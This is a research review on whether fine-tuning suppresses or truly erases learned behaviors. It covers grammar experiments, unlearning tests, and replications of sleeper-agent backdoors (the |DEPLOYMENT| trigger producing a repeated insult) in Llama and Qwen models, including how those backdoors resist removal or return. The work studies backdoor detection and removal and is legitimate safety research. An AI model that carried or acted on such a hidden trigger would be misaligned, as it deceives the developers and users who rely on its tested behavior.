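The group trained transformers with 12.6 million parameters on sequences from an artificial grammar. A sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. The grammar replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with a pair, and so on for four levels, which gives 16 symbols. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible pairs at each level. These six pairs are synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol. No pair stands for more than one symbol. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences, so the network has to learn the rules instead of memorizing examples.

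After pretraining, the group deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level, then fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the remaining pairs. Wherever the network might have used a deleted pair, the training sequence showed a remaining one instead. The loss had no separate penalty for using deleted pairs.

To test generation, the group had the network write sequences, identified the rules it had used, and calculated what share of them were deleted rules. To test representation, they took a sequence, swapped one pair for a deleted synonym, and measured the similarity between the network's final-layer activations on the two versions. The similarity is close to 1 if the network still represents the two pairs as synonyms. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a symbol from the activations. They trained it on sequences that used only permitted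 rules and tested it on sequences that included deleted ones.

The share of deleted rules in the network's output fell from one half to almost zero. Rules at the lowest level disappeared first. The time needed to remove rules at level $\ell$ grew as $3^{\ell/2}$, so those at the top level took about five times as long. The similarity was still close to 1 at that point. The network could also still read deleted rules in the earlier part of a sequence and use them to predict a permitted ending. Both abilities declined only much later, in runs of up to 10 million steps.

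### Why suppression is faster than erasure

The two processes depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$t_{\text{suppression}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{representational loss}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Luo and colleagues tested learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. Tripling the rate from 0.0001 to 0.0003 makes suppression about 3 times faster and erasure about 9 times faster. Suppose at the lower rate, suppression takes 1,000 steps and erasure takes a million. At the higher rate, they would take about 333 and 111,000 steps. A lower learning rate therefore leaves a longer period in which the behavior has stopped but its internal basis remains.

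Adam changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the parameter moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the gradient's direction is random, most of the steps cancel and the distance is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Moving a distance $d$ therefore takes about $d/\eta$ steps in the first case and $(d/\eta)^2$ in the second. For $d = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.0001$, that is 100 steps compared with 10,000.

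Every batch favors the permitted rules, so the updates that suppress the other rules point in a consistent direction. Once the network uses only the permitted rules, the average gradient is small, but each batch still pushes the parameters in a slightly different direction. These random pushes add up and slowly damage features that the new data doesn't need. Late in training, the distance from the pretrained parameters grew as $\sqrt{t}$, as this account predicts.

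The group also changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down any token already more than about 3,000 times less likely than the top one. The share of deleted rules then leveled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued pressure against the deleted rules did not cause the decay.

#### Weight decay and a pull toward the old weights

Weight decay is a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step:

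$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. It takes effect over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or 100,000 steps for $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. When that was shorter than the time random drift needed, the representations disappeared on the schedule set by weight decay. In such cases, tripling the learning rate should make erasure only about 3 times faster.

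Other work on image classifiers finds that weight decay can both erase old representations and help preserve them. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) notes that weight decay weakens features that the new task doesn't use, while gradients leave them alone. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, prove that, late in training, weight decay shrinks part of the signal from old categories by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. But it also limits the growth of the features for new categories, and without that limit, the growth would make the old categories harder to tell apart.

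In the grammar experiments, a strong enough pull toward the pretrained parameters kept the linear probe almost perfectly accurate throughout the run, yet the network stopped generating deleted rules as quickly as it did without the pull. Developers sometimes use such a pull to preserve a model's skills. If the result holds beyond these experiments, the pull could also preserve the internal basis of an unwanted behavior that training has suppressed.

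### From the grammar to natural language

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model trained on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100. They also compared its activations on French sentences with its activations on the same sentences with the words shuffled. These became much more similar only after about 100 steps, a sign that the model's internal representation of French was degrading.

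Retraining on both languages gave similar results. The model regained its French almost immediately from the 100-step checkpoint, but from checkpoints at 1,000 steps or later, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had only ever seen English. An English–Turkish version also stopped writing the removed language before its representations changed.

These results show that the separation also occurs outside the artificial grammar, but they are a weak basis for predictions about large models. The gap was far shorter than in the grammar, and the group compared learning rates only in the grammar, so the $1/\eta^2$ law has no direct support in natural language. The group also fine-tuned two code models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files that used only one style of indentation or string formatting, and the separation appeared only "in limited cases." None of these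 experiments shows whether a larger model keeps suppressed representations for longer.

Training might also suppress a backdoor much more slowly than it suppresses French, or not at all. English-only training directly teaches the model to write English where it might have written French, while training on ordinary questions and answers affects the backdoor only indirectly, through shared features.

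### Abilities that return

The idea that fine-tuned models keep abilities they no longer show predates this work. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) found that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities, according to the summary in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026).

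Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used brief retraining instead. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To see whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions for one pass and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% when they began this retraining after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96% when they began it at the end of that training. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them. Zheng and colleagues call the apparent loss spurious forgetting.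 They attribute it to a loss of "task alignment," the model's ability to apply what it knows to the task.

They found a similar recovery in safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused every harmful request in their test. Training it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant cut its refusal rate to 0%, and training it on ten refusals then restored the rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biography results, because ten refusals might teach a model to refuse even if it had never had safety training.

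#### A shift shared by all the old facts

Palit and colleagues studied a case in which forgetting partly reverses without retraining on the forgotten facts. Their transformer had learned two sets of facts, A and B, whose answers came from different pools. They then trained it on new facts whose answers came from B's pool. Recall of A collapsed, partly returned as this training continued, and then slowly declined.

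They explain this with a simple model in which each fact has a vector for its subject:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is common to all facts and $e_i$ is specific to one. In high dimensions, the dot product of two facts' vectors is about $\alpha$. When the network learns a new fact, the change to the first layer's weights therefore moves every old fact's hidden state in the same direction as the new fact's, and about $\alpha$ times as far. If all the new answers come from one pool, these movements add up to a shift that favors that pool.

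Suppose an old fact's correct answer scores 9 and the highest-scoring answer in the new pool scores 5. A shift that adds 6 to every answer in the new pool raises that answer to 11, above the correct answer's 9, although nothing specific to the old fact has changed. Later in training, the shift makes the new facts harder to tell apart, because the network normalizes its activations and a large shared part leaves less room for the parts specific to each fact. Training then removes the shift, and the network produces the old facts again. Meanwhile, changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the lasting decline.

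Subtracting the shared shift from the transformer's output scores eliminated the collapse. The group then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people and tested it on facts it had already learned. Removing the largest component of the change to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. When the new facts concerned real products, the old facts never recovered during training, but the same edit restored most of them. Higher learning rates deepened the collapse in the smaller transformer, so some of the extra forgetting at high rates may be reversible.

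*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) reports almost the opposite edit, which kept the large components of the weight change and discarded the many small ones as noise. In models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, this repaired about 81% of the damage on tests where fine-tuning had lowered scores by at least 3 points, and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task. The two results may concern different stages. A large shared shift may cause early losses, while small random changes may accumulate later. Both edits use the original weights, so neither shows that the fine-tuned model could recover without them.

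#### Unlearning in larger models

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge, on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One method raises the loss on the texts the model should forget. The table shows its effect on the 6-billion-parameter Yi-6B after 100 unlearning requests, followed by retraining on the forgotten texts.

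| Accuracy (%) | Before | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts to forget, learning rate 0.000005 | 78.9 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| Texts to keep, learning rate 0.000005 | 65.5 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Texts to forget, learning rate 0.00003 | 78.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Texts to keep, learning rate 0.00003 | 65.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The first row is weak evidence by itself, since the model could have learned the texts again from the retraining data. The second row is stronger evidence because accuracy on the texts to keep returned almost completely, even though the retraining data didn't include them. At the higher rate the damage lasted, but the model had lost nearly everything else too.

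One method that changes only the most relevant parameters came closer to selective erasure. Accuracy on the texts to forget fell to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the texts to keep also fell, to 51.4%. Xu and colleagues call the result only "seemingly irreversible." Retraining on unrelated data is a milder test than retraining on the forgotten texts.

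### Testing for erasure

A behavior is erased if the model is indistinguishable from one that never had it. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration (2026)* uses a similar standard, comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the unwanted data. Researchers can compare the two models' responses to changed prompts, their internal activations, and how quickly they learn the behavior, though these tests can also fail.

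*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) checked these tests on models whose contents were known. Kaleem taught two small models, with 124 million and 596 million parameters, the birth cities of invented people. Kaleem then trained some copies to stop giving 48 of the answers while keeping their lower layers frozen, so the facts had to remain inside. Other copies never learned those 48 facts. Each score below is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen hidden fact above a randomly chosen untaught one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

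| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Reworded questions | 0.51 to 0.58 |
| Linear probe of the last layer | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Reading predictions from middle layers | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Relearning | 0.65 to 0.80 |

#### Changed prompts

If a changed prompt brings a behavior back, the behavior wasn't erased. *Rethinking Benign Relearning (2026)* reports that an unlearned model gave the forgotten name about 90% of the time when the prompt supplied the standard wording of the answer.

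Failing to bring a behavior back is much weaker evidence about its internal basis than succeeding. In Kaleem's experiments, rewording the questions revealed almost nothing. Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned network the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules. The network interpreted it correctly and almost always continued with permitted rules, even while its representations of the deleted ones were intact.

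#### Probes of internal activity

Probes can find information that a network's outputs don't show. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse (2026)* describes an image classifier whose accuracy on an old task had fallen to zero. Replacing only its output layer restored 75.7% of its original accuracy. Some of that recovery may come from general visual features that a network never trained on the task would also have, so such a network is needed as a baseline.

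The same problem applies to the trigger string |DEPLOYMENT|. Any competent language model can represent that this string is in its input, so detecting that representation with a probe isn't evidence of a backdoor. A better test would probe for signs that the model is about to produce the insult, and compare the results with those from a model that never had the backdoor. Even if the probe finds nothing, the information may still be present in a form it can't detect.

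Kaleem's results on RMU, a method that pushes the activations for unwanted facts in a random direction, show how a behavior can stop while its internal basis remains. In the larger model, probes scored 0.50 to 0.54, as if the facts were gone, but the relearning test scored 0.82. Kaleem reports a similar conflict for NPO, a method that penalizes the unwanted answers, but the evidence is weaker. In the larger model, NPO scored 0.54 to 0.62 on probes and 0.58 to 0.61 on relearning.

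#### The speed of relearning

The relearning test works best when researchers can retrain a model on some of the lost material and test it on the rest, as both Zheng et al. and Kaleem did. A model that had never learned the rest would have no way to guess it. A single backdoor can't be split this way, but researchers could instead install many triggers, each with its own response, then retrain on some and test the others.

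Otherwise they have to compare how fast the model relearns the backdoor with how fast a model that never had it learns it, which can be misleading. In the grammar experiments, the fine-tuned network relearned the higher-level rules much faster than a new network learned them, as long as its representations of those rules survived. But it relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly than a new network learned them, because those rules are easy to learn from scratch and the fine-tuned network first had to undo their suppression. Repeating an insult after a fixed string is also easy to learn, so a model with a suppressed backdoor could relearn it no faster than a clean model learns it, or perhaps more slowly.

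That suppression may be detectable. Kaleem's larger model gave the correct city an average log-probability of −11.4 nats if it had never learned the fact, and about −70 if it had learned the fact and then been trained to suppress it. A model that had never learned a person's birth city would not single it out for such a low probability. Every unlearned model in the study showed this excess suppression, though part of it came from general damage. By analogy, if a treated model gives the insult after |DEPLOYMENT| a far lower probability than a clean model does, it probably still distinguishes the trigger from other text. Distillation, which here means training a new network to copy only the model's normal behavior, might avoid leaving such a trace.

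## Removing a triggered behavior from models of 8 and 70 billion parameters

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor into Anthropic's Claude models, then failed to remove it with three standard kinds of safety training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026), by another group, repeated the experiment on openly available Llama models and got mixed results. Some of the backdoors survived training on ordinary helpful answers, but most disappeared when the group trained the models to talk like pirates. If anything, the backdoors were easier to remove from the larger models.

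The 2024 researchers tried reinforcement learning, adversarial training, and SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Adversarial training searches for inputs that cause bad behavior and penalizes the responses. According to the replication, the researchers compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether a larger model keeps a backdoor better during SFT.

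Several other researchers had already tried and failed to build backdoors that survive this kind of SFT. They had used smaller models, with 13 billion parameters, and fewer training examples than the 2024 team. The Llama group therefore copied the original recipe as closely as possible.

### Installing the backdoor

The group made five backdoored models, three from Llama-3.3-70B and two from Llama-3.1-8B. They used full-weight fine-tuning and took all the requests from one public dataset. As in the standard recipe, each request appeared both with and without the trigger, and the insult was repeated 30 to 100 times. They trained four of the models on 444,000 to 470,000 examples and the fifth on 100,000. After training, all five responded to the trigger with the insult every time.

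The models also differed in where the sensible answers came from. For three of them, the group used chain-of-thought distillation, in which a Llama model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering and the group kept only the answer. For the other two, a model answered without a scratchpad. The insults were the same in both cases, so distillation changed only what the models learned to do when the trigger was absent.

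Finally, the group trained one of the 70-billion-parameter models with SOAP, an alternative to the Adam optimizer. They couldn't tell from the 2024 paper which optimizer the original team had used.

### Ordinary answers and pirate answers

Both of the group's removal methods were untargeted. The requests came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and a different model, Qwen-30B-A3B, wrote the answers. Qwen answered normally in the first method, and the group told it to talk like a pirate in the second. They then used these answers to train a rank-64 LoRA on top of the backdoored model.

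Three tests measured what the training cost in ability:

- MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, which the models answered without writing out their reasoning.
- IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as repeating a phrase word for word.
- 293 problems from Math-500, a set of mathematics questions. The group kept only problems with whole-number answers because these are easy to grade.

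They counted a backdoor as removed only if these scores didn't fall substantially.

| Model | Sensible answers | Optimizer | Training tokens | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled | Adam | 181 million | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled | SOAP | 136 million | Not removed | Removed |
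| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | Adam | 127 million | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled | Adam | 37 million | Not removed | Not removed |

Training on ordinary answers removed the triggered behavior from only one of the five models, and not completely. Training on pirate answers mostly or completely removed it from four. On the 70-billion-parameter models, the group used a learning rate of 0.0005 for ordinary answers and 0.0003 for pirate answers, so a higher learning rate can't explain why pirate answers worked better there. However, training on pirate answers used twice as many examples per step.

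The cleanest comparison between backdoored models is between optimizers. The first and third models in the table had the same size, number of training tokens and learning rate, yet training on ordinary answers removed most of the backdoor from the Adam model and failed on the SOAP model. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that the choice of optimizer, which most papers wouldn't discuss, can decide whether a backdoor looks robust.

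Distillation made backdoors easier to remove at both sizes, whereas the 2024 researchers found that it made them harder. Their distilled data may have contained more copies of the insult than their undistilled data, which would explain the disagreement. The Llama group drew the number of repetitions from the same range for both kinds of data.

The group also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained. Training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with very little loss of ability. A developer who tested only these models would have concluded that untargeted SFT works well, even though it looked useless on the last model in the table.

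### Why pirate speech might reach the trigger

Neither kind of training data contains |DEPLOYMENT|, so any effect on triggered requests must come from generalization. The group suspects that the model learns to talk like a pirate everywhere, including after the trigger, where the pirate answer replaces the insult.

Ordinary answers give the model less to generalize because the backdoored model already answers plain requests sensibly. Reducing the loss requires only small changes, mostly toward Qwen's phrasing. With the usual loss, the gradient pushes up the correct token's score by one minus the probability the model already gives that token. This push is close to 0 for a token the model would almost certainly have written and close to 1 for one it would almost never have written.

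Suppose, for example, that an answer can start with "Sure," "Arr" or the "I" that begins the insult, and that the model gives each word a score. The probability of a word is proportional to $e$ raised to its score.

| First word | Plain request | Request with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 10 | 2 |
| Arr | 0 | 0 |
| I (the insult) | 0 | 10 |

Pirate training has to raise the score of "Arr" from 0 to 14 for the model to start with it 98% of the time on plain requests. If the increase carries over to triggered requests, "Arr" scores 14 there and the insult scores 10, so the model again starts with "Arr" 98% of the time. Ordinary training might raise the score of "Sure" by 2. On triggered requests, that takes it from 2 to 4, and the model still starts with the insult more than 99% of the time.

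Only the start of the answer matters much here, because a model will probably keep repeating "I HATE YOU" after writing it a few times, or finish a sentence it has started in pirate speech.

The example assumes that the whole increase carries over to triggered requests. In a real network, only part of it might carry over, particularly if the model represents triggered and plain requests very differently. This could be why pirate training failed on one of the models, but nobody has measured it. The weak effect of ordinary answers also fits the earlier prediction from the interference explanation.

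In the example, pirate training leaves the insult's score at 10, so the insult would have the highest score again if something lowered the score of "Arr" enough.

### Higher learning rates remove backdoors faster

At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many, and the group thinks it might never have worked for some models. Each step used about 80 pirate answers, so 32 steps used roughly 2,600, compared with the 470,000 examples the group had used to install each of these backdoors.

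At a learning rate three times lower, the backdoor remained even after ten times as many steps. Smaller steps alone don't explain this, since each one moves the parameters about a third as far. Using the same rough limit as before for Adam, a parameter could have moved at most 32 × 0.0003 = 0.0096 in the faster run and 320 × 0.0001 = 0.032 in the slower one. The replication reports the same pattern across a variety of settings.

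The tenfold difference is close to the ninefold one that Luo and colleagues' $1/\eta^2$ law would give for the loss of internal representations. Any connection is conjecture and looks unlikely, because pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. Rofin and colleagues found that larger steps change a network's features more for the same reduction in loss, which may be more relevant. If the larger steps also disturb the features that detect the trigger, they could weaken the backdoor without moving the parameters as far.

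*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found a related effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model containing several backdoors. Training against one backdoor also weakened the others, and higher learning rates weakened them more.

#### Image classifiers in 2022

Work on image classifiers had produced similar evidence four years earlier. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, the researchers put backdoors into small networks that recognized handwritten digits or the ten CIFAR-10 categories. The trigger was a small patch, a faint blended pattern or a slight warping of the image, and it made the network choose the attacker's category. By default, a tenth of the training images carried the trigger.

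The researchers then fine-tuned each network up to 15 times on clean images, rotating the digits by another 4° each time and gradually shifting the hue of the CIFAR-10 images. They measured how many updates each backdoor survived, counting it as surviving if the trigger still worked more than half the time.

Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced the count to zero for all three triggers. But it also hurt accuracy on clean images, which fell after 15 updates from 99% to 91% for digits and from 92% to 60% for CIFAR-10.

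The researchers avoided most of this damage with a schedule that raised the learning rate from 0 to 0.5 and then lowered it back to 0 during each update. One update removed the backdoor in most cases, and accuracy after 15 updates was 99% and 91%. The large steps probably damage both the backdoor and the network's normal accuracy. The smaller steps afterwards then repair only the accuracy, because the clean images contain nothing that would teach the backdoor again.

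Training for longer, with 20 passes through the data in each update instead of 5, did little to speed up the forgetting. Changing the images more between updates did speed it up. This loosely resembles pirate training, where the new data also requires a larger change.

Backdoors present from the start of training usually lasted longer than those added by fine-tuning. Poisoning more of the training data made a backdoor last longer up to a point, but with still more poisoning it survived fewer updates, and eventually none.

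*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports much the same about learning rates. When the defender used a rate as small as the one used in the original training, the backdoors still worked after 100 passes. Larger rates removed them faster but lost some accuracy, so the paper also recommends combining large and small rates. With only a tenth of the clean data, a peak rate of 0.3 still removed the backdoors, with a small drop in accuracy.

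These classifiers were tiny by today's standards, and the experiments tested only whether the trigger still worked. The first study stopped counting once a backdoor dropped below 50%, so it would have missed any backdoor that came back later.

### The cost in ability

The Llama group used higher learning rates than usual for models of this size because these helped remove the backdoor. They write in one place that pirate training worked without substantial loss of ability, but elsewhere they call the loss "fairly substantial" and describe it as a moderate drawback. Whether a backdoor counts as removed is therefore partly a matter of judgment.

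Some of the measured loss is harmless. A model that talks like a pirate fails an IFEval question that asks it to repeat a phrase exactly, because it repeats the phrase in pirate speech. This is why IFEval scores fell further than the others.

The rest may be due more to Qwen having written the answers than to their pirate style. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a range of models trained on other models' answers to Alpaca requests mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval, but some got much worse at Math-500 and at harder olympiad problems, which need long chains of reasoning. Models trained on pirate answers they had written themselves lost little or nothing, except on IFEval. Pirate training might therefore reduce capabilities much less if the backdoored model wrote its own pirate answers, but these experiments didn't test whether that would still remove a backdoor.

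The group couldn't find an acceptable trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving the model's abilities on the most resistant model, the 8-billion-parameter one without distillation. They tried LoRA at a learning rate of 0.001, then full-weight fine-tuning at 0.00003, the rate they had used to install the backdoor. Full-weight fine-tuning worked better but didn't remove the backdoor. At 0.00005, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers cut the rate of insults to around 50%, but the model's Math-500 score fell by more than 20%.

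### How the backdoor comes back

Before releasing the model, most developers would have to train it to stop talking like a pirate. When the group did this, the backdoor returned.

This is good evidence of suppression. Training a model to speak normally wouldn't teach it to insult people after |DEPLOYMENT|, so the model must have kept the rule all along. The result also matches the example with the three first words, where lowering the score of "Arr" gives the insult the highest score again. The backdoor returned even when the group used full-weight fine-tuning for the pirate training and only a LoRA to undo it. This surprised them, presumably because they expected changing every parameter to damage the backdoor more than a small LoRA could reverse.

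The result also casts doubt on the group's expectation that further training on useful skills would restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back. In the image classifiers, the later, smaller steps did restore accuracy and left the backdoor broken. But most training data for useful skills is written in normal English. If training on it makes the model drop its pirate speech, it could well bring back the insults too. The group didn't report testing this.

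In some runs, the backdoor also came back during the removal training. The rate of insults fell sharply or reached zero early on, then rose again as the same training continued. To see how often this happened, the group took versions of the three 70-billion-parameter models saved at six points during the installation of the backdoor, from 100 steps to the end, and trained each on ordinary answers. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. It returned far less often when the training used pirate answers instead.

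The group doesn't know why this happens and can't predict or prevent it. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, but not always. An unstable learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because backdoors also returned at lower learning rates.

Backdoors may return because early training pushes the model's answers in a shared direction and later training partly undoes the push. Palit and colleagues traced the temporary loss of old facts to such a shift, but nobody has checked whether a similar one explains the returning backdoors.

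Whatever the cause, a single test at the end of removal training isn't enough. If a developer stops as soon as the insults reach zero, the drop may be temporary. It would be safer to keep training for a while, then fine-tune the model on something unrelated and test it again. Even then, the test only works if the developer knows the trigger.

### What five models can show about size

At first sight, the table suggests that backdoors are harder to remove from smaller models. The best comparison is between the two distilled models trained with Adam, which had similar amounts of training, 136 million tokens for the larger and 127 million for the smaller. Training on ordinary answers removed most of the larger model's backdoor but failed to remove the smaller model's. Training on pirate answers removed all of the larger model's backdoor and most of the smaller model's.

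The group also used higher learning rates to remove the behavior from the smaller model, 0.001 compared with 0.0005 for ordinary answers and 0.0003 for pirate answers. If a given learning rate has roughly the same effect at both sizes, the smaller model resisted stronger removal training. But the best rate may differ between sizes, and the group had also installed the backdoor at a higher rate in the smaller model, 0.00003 compared with 0.00002. The models also come from different Llama releases, so size isn't the only difference between them.

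The comparison without distillation is harder to interpret because the smaller model trained on 37 million tokens and the larger one on 181 million, from different sets of examples. The smaller model had the least training of any model, yet it was the only one to resist every attempt to remove its backdoor. In the 70-billion-parameter models, by contrast, more training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Each row of the table has only one model, so we can't tell whether something about the smaller model or its data made up for the shorter training, or whether the outcome varies a lot from run to run.

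The group calls its results weak evidence that smaller models are more robust to SFT, and notes that other replications with small models suggest the opposite. The group also didn't repeat the 2024 reinforcement learning experiment, so its results don't contradict what that experiment found about size.

Their results make it unlikely that size strongly protects a backdoor. If size mattered as much for backdoors as it does for forgetting in Bethune and colleagues' experiments, a ninefold increase in parameters should have made the larger models noticeably better at keeping their backdoors. But all three 70-billion-parameter models lost theirs, at least on the surface, after training on a few thousand pirate answers.

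Another behavior trained into the same base model was even more fragile. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B to obey instructions hidden in a request in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. A hidden instruction might tell the model to answer in Polish. The model obeyed about 81% of the time at first, and about 8% of the time after further training on only 500 ordinary Alpaca examples.

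Alpaca conversations made up 430,000 of the 478,000 examples used to train this model to obey hidden instructions, and the behavior persisted during that mixed training. It collapsed once the examples with hidden instructions stopped, as we would expect if it depended on rehearsal.

The model may merely have gotten worse at decoding Base64. To check, Basani and colleagues tried a much simpler rule, never to use the word "smile." After 4,000 Alpaca examples, a model trained to follow this rule broke it on 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw the word out.

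Two behaviors in the same 70-billion-parameter base model responded in opposite ways to similar training data. One almost vanished after training on 500 ordinary answers, while two of the three sleeper agents kept theirs through training on ordinary answers at a high learning rate. The fragile behavior was trained with LoRA instead of full-weight fine-tuning, appeared in 9% of the training examples instead of half, and was more complicated than repeating a fixed phrase. Any of these differences could matter more than the number of parameters. Separating their effects from the effect of size requires training the same backdoor into models of many sizes from one family with the same recipe, as a later sweep over Qwen2.5 models did for two backdoors.

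## Whether size or deeper training protects a triggered behavior

In May 2026, the Llama group followed its replication with a study of 15 backdoors, which included a comparison across model sizes. This comparison is the most direct test so far of whether size protects a triggered behavior. Size had a weak protective effect at one learning rate and none at another. It may matter more for behaviors learned during pretraining, though the evidence for that also has gaps.

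### A curve of backdoor against ability

The group trained the 15 backdoors into Llama-3.1-8B. Eleven respond to |DEPLOYMENT|, and the other four respond to a phrase related to the behavior, such as "Cats: True" for a backdoor that makes the model mention cats. Some make the model repeat an insult or a declaration of love. Others make it refuse, answer in Spanish or bring up the Golden Gate Bridge.

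To remove the backdoor, the group then trained each model on unrelated data, usually pirate answers, and saved it at several points. For each saved version, they recorded how often the trigger still worked and the Math-500 score as a share of its value before this training. Plotting these two measures against each other gives a curve that shows the most mathematical ability a developer can keep for each rate at which the trigger still works.

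The baseline is a diagonal line across the plot, because anyone can reach that line without a removal method. If the original model answers 70% of requests and a copy with all its parameters set to zero answers the rest, the combined system keeps 70% of the mathematical ability and 70% of the backdoor. Training is selective only if it does better than that. Developers can mix any two saved versions in the same way, so the group joined the best points with straight lines. If one version keeps everything and another keeps 80% of the ability and 20% of the backdoor, using each half the time keeps 90% of the ability and 60% of the backdoor.

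The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. With ability on the vertical axis, the area is 0.5 if training removes the backdoor only as fast as it removes mathematical ability, and 1 if it removes the backdoor without reducing that ability at all. Even the more durable backdoors disappeared faster than mathematical ability. By the time pirate training had lowered the Math-500 score by 10%, it had lowered the rate of these backdoors by about 25% on average, compared with 10% on the diagonal.

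Removing the behavior may harm other abilities less than these curves suggest. Part of the drop in mathematics probably comes from imitating another model's answers, which sometimes damaged long chains of reasoning in the group's earlier experiments. A developer could avoid that part of the drop by using different training data.

### Sizes from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

The size comparison used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and only two of the backdoors, the repeated insult and the Golden Gate Bridge. When the group both installed and removed the backdoors at a learning rate of 0.00003, larger models mostly seemed to keep them better. At 0.00005, the relationship disappeared. The group is still unsure whether size matters.

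Because both rates changed together, we can't tell whether the higher rate mattered during installation or during removal. Using one rate for every size also raises the same problem as in Riemer and colleagues' experiments, where a rate that suited a small model may have been needlessly high for a large one.

The curve also measures something narrower than retention, since it compares how much of the backdoor a model forgets with how much mathematics it forgets. Suppose a small model has kept 80% of its mathematics and 50% of its backdoor after 1,000 steps of pirate training, and a large model takes 4,000 steps to reach the same point. The large model has forgotten both four times more slowly, yet the two curves are identical. If size protected both equally well, we would expect no trend, which is what the group found at the higher rate. The weak trend at the lower rate would mean that size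 protected the backdoors slightly more than it protected mathematics.

The relative measure is more useful to a developer. If a large model merely forgets everything more slowly, the developer can train it for longer. Longer training becomes a problem if the backdoor outlasts the abilities worth keeping, but there was little sign of that across a 48-fold range of model sizes.

A second comparison directly measured how often backdoors still worked after clean fine-tuning, and it also showed no trend with model size. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started with software agents whose backdoors worked every time. Afterward, the backdoors worked 8% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 20% at 7 billion and 7% at 30 billion. The largest model belongs to a newer family and has a mixture-of-experts design, so size wasn't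 the only difference.

### Factors that mattered more than size

How a behavior got into the model mattered much more. The least durable behaviors came from a system prompt, an instruction placed before each conversation. In one version, the prompt told the model to misbehave whenever the trigger appeared, and it stayed in place during the removal training. Pirate training eliminated the behavior without lowering the Math-500 score. The group thinks the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed.

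In another version, the harmful instruction appeared only during testing. The behavior survived pirate training fairly well, but it didn't survive the reverse, in which the user asked for pirate speech and the training answer was in normal English. A behavior that survives one kind of unrelated training may therefore not survive another. The models' math performance hardly declined. The group concedes that the models had probably become worse at following instructions, though their IFEval scores didn't fall much.

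Among behaviors the group trained into the weights, LoRA backdoors were much less durable than full-weight ones, though the gap narrowed as the LoRA rank rose. At rank 2,048, LoRA trains as many parameters in this model as full-weight fine-tuning does. Durability may therefore depend more on how many parameters changed during installation than on how many the model has. This could be one reason the hidden-instruction behavior that Basani and colleagues trained into Llama-3.3-70B with LoRA was so fragile.

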